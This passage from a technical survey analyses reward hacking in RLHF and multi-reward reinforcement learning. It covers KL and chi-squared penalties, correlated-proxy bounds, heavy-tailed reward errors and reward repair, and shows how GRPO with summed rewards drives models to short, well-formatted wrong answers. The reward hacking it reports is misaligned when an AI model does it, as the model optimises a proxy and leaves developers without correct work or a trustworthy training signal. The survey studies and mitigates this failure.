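Keeping the policy close to the reference policy helps but doesn't remove the problem. If the reference policy isn't already the best policy under the penalised objective, and $D$ covers everything, then a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. For any fixed error and penalty strength, though, the trained policy can still be bad if some of the worst behaviour is rare enough in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for Bradley–Terry training with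 a KL penalty and comparisons drawn from the reference policy.

The exact solution under a KL penalty shows why. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response one time in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy will give it about half the time if the reward model scores it just 1.4 points above the alternatives, since $e^{1.4/0.1}$ is about a million. With $\beta = 1$, the lead would have to be 14 points. A stronger penalty therefore protects against larger scoring errors, but a large enough error can still overcome it.

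These worst-case results show that a bad reward model could have a low error, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri's summary therefore treats them as only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

### Measuring the move

How much damage a mistake does depends on how much more often the trained policy gives the affected response. The chi-squared divergence measures this in a way that suits average errors:

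$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

If a policy goes from giving two responses equally often to always giving one of them, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.69. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the chi-squared divergence is 100 but the KL divergence is only 0.08. KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared depends on the ratio itself.

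Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define a coverage coefficient, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy's responses from the reward model's training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's mean absolute error on the new responses is at most this coefficient times its root-mean-square error on the training data. If the training-data error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1 when the divergence is 3 and 0.5 when it is 99. They also separate the shift in prompts from the shift in responses, because a KL penalty controls only the shift in responses.

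### Correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the size of the error with a correlation. Let $\mu_\pi$ be a policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to one, so that $J$ and $J^*$ are average rewards per step. Let $\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ be the standard deviations of the proxy reward and the true reward under the reference policy. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is

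$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{R^*(s,a)-J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^*}\right]$$

and the definition of a correlated proxy requires only that $\rho > 0$. The proxy can be wildly wrong about behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never shows. Their main theorem covers any policy $\pi$ that never does anything the reference policy never does:

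$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, which the developer can observe. The second is the upper limit on how much of that gain could be spurious. It grows with the distance moved and with $1-\rho^2$, the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward doesn't account for.

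In the proof, both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages, so the proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. The rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward, and dividing it by $\rho$ gives the true reward's gain in standard deviations.

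Suppose the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation:

| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain if $\rho = 0.9$ | Guaranteed true gain if $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.14 | −1.46 |

A negative entry means that the theorem does not rule out a loss. The smallest possible divergence here is 1, because the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

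The theorem's lower bound is conservative in that first row. A policy can reach the limit only by changing each response's probability in proportion to its proxy score, and the true gain is then exactly $\rho$ standard deviations (0.9 or 0.5 here). If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the same geometry gives a sharper bound of $\rho g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(\chi^2-g^2)}$. This bound falls to zero at the same point as the original, when $\chi^2 = g^2/(1-\rho^2)$, so the test for avoiding a loss doesn't change. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward with a given correlation to the proxy.

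Laidlaw and colleagues turn their own bound into the objective

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is $0.44\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $0.87\sigma$ at 0.5. Perfect optimisation of this objective can't do worse than the reference policy, because keeping the reference policy is always an option, but it may not do better. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

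The theorem guarantees small regret only if the reference policy is already good, because the new policy's regret is at most the reference policy's regret minus the guaranteed gain.

A low average squared error ensures a high correlation. If that error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, $\rho$ is at least 0.9. Bradley–Terry rewards can include a different arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would distort the correlation across prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before computing $\rho$ removes these constants. The theorem still holds because training doesn't change how often each prompt appears.

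### The correlation of a weighted sum

With several objectives, the proxy is a weighted sum, and its correlation with the true reward depends on the weights and on how the objectives vary together. If reward $m$ has standard deviation $\sigma_m$ and correlation $\rho_m$ with the true reward, and rewards $m$ and $k$ have correlation $c_{mk}$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_m w_m\sigma_m\rho_m}{\sqrt{\sum_m\sum_k w_m w_k\,\sigma_m\sigma_k\,c_{mk}}}$$

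Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a standard deviation of 1, the reward models for both are perfect, and people value the two equally. By mistake, the developer gives one a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25. If the two rewards have correlation $c$, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{1.25+0.75\,c}}$$

| Correlation between the objectives | Correlation of the sum with the true reward | Guaranteed gain when the proxy gain and divergence are both 1 | Divergence at which that proxy gain guarantees nothing |
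|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 13 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 5 |
| −0.68 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 1.8 |

The same mistake in the weights is much more serious when the objectives conflict. The proxy equals half the sum of the two rewards plus a quarter of their difference, and only the sum matters to people. When the objectives conflict, the sum varies little across responses, while the difference varies a lot. In the last row, the difference accounts for 57% of the proxy's variance, compared with 20% when the objectives are uncorrelated.

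A correlation of −0.68 is realistic. If the scores were normally distributed, it would produce the 26% agreement that Lee and colleagues measured on dialogue data. With the right weights, $\rho$ would be 1 however strongly the objectives conflicted. But conflict makes the guarantee more sensitive to the exchange rate between the rewards, and that rate can't be learned from separate comparisons for each objective.

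The correlation also depends on the reference policy. Two rewards that rise together across a weak model's responses may conflict across a better model's. A developer who trains in stages and uses each new policy as the next reference would have to remeasure the correlation at each stage.

### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings where optimising the proxy makes things worse:

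- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. The unpenalised policy parks a car on the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway never has to slow down.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- For a language model, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
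- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The experiments compared penalties on the occupancy measure with penalties on the action probabilities in each state, using both KL and chi-squared divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best setting of each kind of penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

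| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

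In glucose control, the occupancy penalty achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would give, while the action penalties achieved none of it. Chi-squared was the best occupancy penalty in every environment except the pandemic simulator, where KL did slightly better.

For the language model, the best KL penalty reached 16.81, so chi-squared's lead was small. Chi-squared's main advantage was reliability, as it beat the reference policy at five settings spanning a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two neighbouring settings. GPT-4o mini separately compared each run's answers with the reference policy's. The five chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time, while the KL runs won 12% to 54%, because one of them hacked the reward.

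These experiments show that the penalty can work, but they don't test the guarantee closely. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best settings, which a developer couldn't do. In the four environments without a language model, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty was about $0.2\sigma$, which matches the theorem only if the correlation is about 0.98.

In glucose control, a penalty of $1.0\sigma$ gave a true reward of −113.3, well below the reference policy's, although in theory that penalty is safe for any positive correlation. The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and an exact divergence, but the method has to estimate the divergence. It trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and uses its output as the log-ratio of their occupancy measures.

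### Small changes over many steps

A penalty on action probabilities can fail in long tasks because small changes add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin at every step. Each action looks normal, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no action penalty based on a standard family of divergences, which includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in general. In their counterexample, the agent can move from a good state to a bad one but cannot return. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state than in the good one, but it matches the true reward in other states often enough to be positively correlated with it.

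Suppose the reference policy leaves the good state 1% of the time at each step, the new policy leaves it 2% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99. The KL divergence between their action probabilities in the good state is only 0.004, but the discounted share of time spent in that state falls from 50% to 34%. If we divide both leaving rates by ten and lengthen the horizon tenfold, the KL divergence falls to 0.0004, but the drop in time spent in the good state stays about the same. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' state occupancy measures is about 0.11 in both cases.

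For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical. With KL, they are also identical if we count each token as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The difference would matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the environment also affects what happens next.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) argues that a KL penalty doesn't make training robust enough, because policies can move into regions where the reward model had little data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a condition under which the penalty fails completely. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly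 than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and the new policy gives such responses with probability $10/t$:

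| Threshold $t$ | How often the new policy exceeds it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The gain stays the same while the KL penalty almost vanishes. If the true reward is light-tailed, the change in its average vanishes along with the KL divergence, so the whole gain is error. The chi-squared divergence grows instead, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem assumes only a finite variance. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, exceeding 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 10.

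If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This can fail without independence, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come from responses in that range with large errors, and the average true reward levels off at 1 as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues give this example for a policy that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold, and put the limit at 0. The limit is 1 there too, because responses in that range with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.

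Two open reward models were tested to see which case applies in practice. Their scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one found in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavier tail.

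Light tails haven't prevented reward hacking, however. Kwa and colleagues note that true reward fell under strong optimisation in earlier experiments, and they suspect that errors depend on the true reward. Capping the reward could make a heavy tail harmless, but it does damage when the extremes are real. A trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. When a developer adds several rewards, a heavy tail in any one of them normally makes the sum heavy-tailed.

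### How averaging reward models helps

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the effect of KL-penalised training. If $\pi^*$ is the exact solution for a proxy $r$, the change in any other reward $r'$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r'] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

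The fraction is each response's new probability divided by its old one. If the proxy overrates a response by $e$, training on the proxy makes that response's probability $\exp(e/\beta)$ times what training on the true reward would have made it, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This multiplier grows exponentially with the error and with $1/\beta$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the same of the resulting loss of true reward, but that loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

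They also show that the difference in true reward between training on two reward functions is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the true reward times the root-mean-square difference between the two functions under the reference policy. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant is at most about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion when $\beta = 0.1$. As in Fluri and colleagues' results, accuracy on the reference policy's responses guarantees little when optimisation is strong.

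Averaging several reward models reduces the error. If a developer trains $n$ models independently in the same way, the gap between the policy trained on their average and the policy trained on the expected reward model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the expected model is correct, the policy therefore approaches the one trained on the true reward. Averaging does not remove mistakes that the models share, which explains the herding that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

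Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and each model's error combines a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.6, both unrelated to the true reward. One model's correlation with the true reward is 0.83. Averaging nine models raises it to 0.94, but averaging more models cannot raise it above 0.96.

This argument applies to several reward models that measure the same quality. Averaging a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model is different because their disagreement mostly reflects a real trade-off, not noise that should cancel out.

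When rewards conflict, a developer can also use the covariance formula to estimate, before training, how each objective would change under any weights and any $\beta$. To do this, the developer samples responses from the reference policy and scores them on every objective. In tests on summarisation and safety, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in the reward being optimised, though small values of $\beta$ need more. The estimates assume perfect optimisation, and three common training algorithms fell well short of it. Developers also can't use the estimates to detect a mistake about a response too rare to appear in the sample.

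### Repairing the reward with feedback

A developer can correct the proxy where the policy exploits it, instead of limiting the policy permanently. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start from a hand-written reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and the reference policy's, and refit $g$.

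The method adds a penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss to keep corrections small. The penalty applies to both runs in a pair if the original proxy ranked them correctly, but only to the preferred run if it ranked them wrongly. The method therefore tends to lower the reward of bad behaviour instead of raising the reward of good behaviour, which suits proxies that are too optimistic.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This holds under the following conditions:

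- The two extra penalties fade to zero over time.
- Preferences contain no mistakes and depend on regret, and the reward model assumes this too.
- The data include a comparison between every run that the trained policy could produce and every run that the reference policy could produce.
- The repaired reward agrees with every recorded preference, and the trained policy is optimal for it.

If the policy hasn't changed, people have already compared all its behaviour with the reference policy's. If the reference policy were better, the repaired reward would reflect that, and the trained policy wouldn't be optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy ever stops changing. Other theorems in the paper limit the total regret during learning, but they assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that the method explores in ways the experiments didn't.

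The experiments used simulated preferences in four of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, all except the language model. With the same number of comparisons, the method matched or beat every alternative, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. The simulated labelers judged by total reward and made random mistakes, so the theorem's conditions didn't hold. In glucose control, training longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance, so a reward that is good enough for one amount of optimisation may not be good enough for more.

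When objectives conflict, a developer could apply the same method to the weighted sum of the rewards and ask people which behaviour is better overall. The correction could then fix either a bad trade-off or an error in one reward, but only for behaviour that people had compared.

### Which quantities a developer can measure

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward, and its standard deviation | Score samples from both policies | None |
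| Divergence for single responses | Compare the probabilities that the two policies give to sampled responses | A few rare responses can dominate the chi-squared estimate |
| Divergence of occupancy measures | Train a discriminator on both policies' behaviour | The estimate can be unstable |
| Correlation with the true reward | Ask people to rate a sample of the reference policy's responses | Ratings need a meaningful scale, and people may share the reward model's blind spots |
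| Tail of the error | Look at the highest scores and have people check them | The most extreme responses may never appear |
| Shared error of several reward models | Compare their average with human ratings | Agreement between the models reveals nothing about it |
| Data coverage of the worst policies | No practical method | It requires knowing the true reward and every bad policy |

The correlation is the most useful of these to estimate. Random noise in people's ratings lowers the measured correlation, which is the safer error because it makes the penalty stronger than necessary. A bias shared by the raters and the reward model, such as a preference for confident answers, makes the measured correlation too high and the penalty too weak.

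A developer can also test the floor directly after training by asking people to rate responses from the trained policy and the reference policy. This test doesn't require knowing the correlation or the divergence, but it covers only the prompts tested and can miss rare failures.

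## How combined rewards favour the easiest objective

Limiting how far a policy moves mainly guards against errors in the reward, but training can also fail at its main goal when every reward is accurate, if one is much easier to earn than the others. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and a controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. The format and length rewards scored those answers correctly, and accuracy fell because they were added to the accuracy reward.

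### Scoring responses against a group

Most of the experiments on this problem use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples $n$ responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the group. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group has mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the response's advantage is

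$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If one receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, its advantage is 2.65 and theirs is −0.38. Because of the division by $s$, these advantages would be the same if the successful response had received 0.01 instead of 1.

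### A model with two rewards

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model of a single prompt. The primary reward might be for correctness and the auxiliary reward for brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. The policy can either guess quickly, work the problem out, or do something useless.

| Action | Earns both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-favouring (guess) | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
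| Primary-favouring (work it out) | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that a response satisfies both rewards. The primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't satisfy both rewards.

An aggregation rule $f$ is symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the result, as with a plain sum. Under such a rule, the guess has a higher expected reward than the serious attempt by

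$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

With probability $\eta$ both actions earn both rewards, so they tie. Otherwise, the guess earns one reward for certain, while the serious attempt earns one only with probability $\rho$.

Li and colleagues' first theorem covers any symmetric rule that rewards one success more than none, and two at least as much as one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, repeating GRPO's average update drives the probability of the guess to 1 from any starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability, even one that strongly favours the serious attempt. The proof uses the fact that a response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the guess has a higher average advantage than the serious attempt throughout training.

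The result is not peculiar to GRPO, since the guess simply has the higher expected total. An exact optimiser would choose it too.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on what people want. If the true reward is $w_P R_P + w_A R_A$, the serious attempt is better than the guess by

$$(1-\eta)\,(\rho\, w_P - w_A)$$

so training on a symmetric rule hacks the true reward exactly when $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. Compatibility affects the size of the loss but not whether there is one.

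Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$, and the true weights are 0.9 for the primary reward and 0.1 for the auxiliary one. The guess gets the primary reward 10% of the time and the auxiliary reward every time, so its true reward is $0.9\times0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19$. The serious attempt gets the primary reward 91% of the time and the auxiliary reward 10% of the time, so its true reward is 0.83. Under the plain sum, the guess scores 1.10 and the serious attempt 1.01. The plain sum therefore favours the guess by 0.09, although its true reward is 0.64 lower.

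Li and colleagues also simulated this case, starting from a policy that chose the serious attempt 45% of the time, the guess 5% and the null action 50%. True reward rose and then fell, as in the recommender example. Here it rose because the policy stopped choosing the null action, then fell towards 0.19 as the guess replaced the serious attempt.

On a prompt so hard that $\rho = 0.1$, the same true weights give $0.09 < 0.1$, so the quick guess is slightly better. If people care only about the primary reward, the guess is worse whenever $\rho$ is above zero.

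The model has no action that reliably earns both rewards. If the policy could learn to give a short correct answer with probability $q$, and otherwise earned nothing, the plain sum would favour that over guessing whenever $2q > 1+\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the policy would have to succeed more than 55% of the time. Adding rewards is therefore much less dangerous when the model can learn to earn both at once.

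### Two different failures

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems and gave an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens. The first two columns below give the 4-billion-parameter model's results on new problems. The other two show what each trained policy would score under two possible proxy rewards.

| Training reward | Correct | Short | Plain sum | Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 |
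|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Correctness alone | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Plain sum | 20.7% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.28 |
| Brevity credit only for correct answers | 43.8% | 70.5% | 1.14 | 0.46 |

Both sums produced a model that gave bare answers of about nine tokens, which were right one time in five. This policy scores highest in the table under the plain sum, which is the developer's own reward, so the fault lies in the equal weights rather than in the training.

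The weighted sum, by contrast, scores careful answers at 0.47 and bare guesses at 0.28, yet training on it still ended in bare guesses. The reward ranks the two policies sensibly, but the optimiser failed to find the better one.

### Why a small weight doesn't help

The second failure occurs because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose brevity has a weight of 0.1 and that, on a hard prompt, none of the eight responses is correct and one is short. The short response gets a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0, so its advantage is 2.65, the same as it would be with a weight of 1. Whenever a group contains no correct response, the auxiliary reward has its full effect, however small its weight.

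How small the auxiliary weight must be therefore depends on how hard the prompts are. In the two-reward model with $\eta = 0$, GRPO selects the serious attempt at $\rho = 0.7$ if the auxiliary weight is below 0.88 of the primary weight. At $\rho = 0.3$, the limit is 0.21 if the starting policy mostly makes serious attempts. If it mostly guesses, even an auxiliary weight of one thousandth is too large. A real training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so one weight has to work for all of them.

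The limit also varies between models. In a second test, Li and colleagues added an auxiliary reward for negative final answers to imitate a flaw in an automatic grader. The correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model almost matched the results of training on correctness alone, while the smaller model gave negative answers nearly 100% of the time. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and the lower ones only delayed the collapse.

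A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight stays small. In the two-reward model, it selects the serious attempt whenever $w_A/w_P$ is below $\rho$. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on language models only with equal weights, and it collapsed, as the theory predicts. Yuan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the algorithm matters. With the same three rewards and equal weights, average accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO and 54.3% under PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group.

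### Normalising each reward separately

When GRPO trains on a sum of rewards, it also gives more influence to whichever reward varies most. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has very little influence on training.

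In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward, and the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability.

Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each of the $K$ rewards within the group before adding them:

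$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{s_k}$$

Each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, whatever its scale. In the translation task, GPT-4o mini preferred the MO-GRPO model's output to the starting model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrive at nearly the same formula for a different reason. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better response now satisfies both rewards. Standardising each reward before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as the developer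 adds rewards.

In tests with a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Both methods greatly reduced the number of overlong answers. Under both, the model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. GDPO's normalisation helped the model recover, but did not stop it from favouring the easier reward at first.

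Normalisation didn't preserve the main goal in Li and colleagues' brevity test, where training with MO-GRPO led to the same nine-token guesses as training with the plain sum. Their first theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO can give different advantages to a response that earns only the primary reward and one that earns only the auxiliary reward. In their simulation with $\rho = 0.9$, MO-GRPO selected the guess when compatibility was 0.1 but kept the serious attempt when it was 0.2. Differences in compatibility may explain the conflicting results, since a limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room to solve many problems, whereas fewer than 1% of the starting models' answers in the brevity test were both correct and under 200 tokens. If no response in a group is correct, the correctness term is zero for all of them, so only brevity affects the update.

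Ichihara and colleagues present MO-GRPO as removing the need to tune scales by hand, but even when rewards have the same spread, someone still has to decide how much each should count. If eight responses are almost equally harmless, standardising each reward turns tiny differences in harmlessness into advantages as large as those from big differences in helpfulness.

### Minimums, constraints and penalties

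Li and colleagues tested several other rules. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Rule | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
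| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.387 |
| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Auxiliary credit only for correct answers | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

The minimum of the rewards gives no credit for a short wrong answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it also gives no credit for a long correct answer, so the policy has no reason to learn to solve the problem first. On the larger model, a bare guess earns credit under the minimum about 20% of the time. The policy in the last row gives a short correct answer 33% of the time, so it would score higher under the minimum, but training on the minimum never reached that score.

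The softer "and" rule, which adds the log-sigmoids of the rewards, does not prevent training from favouring the easiest objective when each reward is either 0 or 1. Each log-sigmoid then takes only two values, so their sum is a rescaled version of the plain sum of rewards, and GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

In the constrained run, the method added pressure for brevity only until half the answers were short, then reduced it to zero within about twenty steps. The model trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run but never recovered. Once nearly all its responses were bare guesses, GRPO had few worked solutions to reinforce. This result is stronger evidence of the risk of lock-in than of a general problem with constraints, because the constraint protected brevity and not correctness.

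*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* proposes a method for image generators, and a version of it also collapsed in all four settings. This version rewards responses near the group's Pareto front, and a short wrong answer is on that front unless the group includes a short correct one.

Adding a KL penalty didn't make the plain sum work. With $\beta = 0.01$ the models still collapsed, and with $\beta = 1$ they barely learned anything. These values differ by a factor of 100, so a value between them might have worked better.

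### Auxiliary credit only when the main goal is met

Li and colleagues' method, Trust-Anchored Gating, selects one reward as the anchor and gives no credit for the others until a response satisfies the anchor.

To choose the anchor, the developer trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone, for 300 steps in these experiments. The developer then measures each copy's KL divergence from the starting model per generated token and picks the reward whose copy has the lowest value. The developer uses the copies only for this choice and begins the main training from the starting model.

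The idea is that shortcuts are usually responses the starting model almost never gives. Suppose a copy learns to give one such response 5% of the time, up from one in a million. The divergence is about 0.49 when measured on the copy's responses, as in the usual KL penalty, but only 0.05 when measured on the starting model's responses, because those hardly ever include the shortcut. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on brevity moved it 4.2 times as far as training it on correctness by the first measure, but only 0.2 times as far by the second, so the second measure would have made brevity the anchor.

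If the anchor is $R_P$ and there is one auxiliary reward, the combined reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1.

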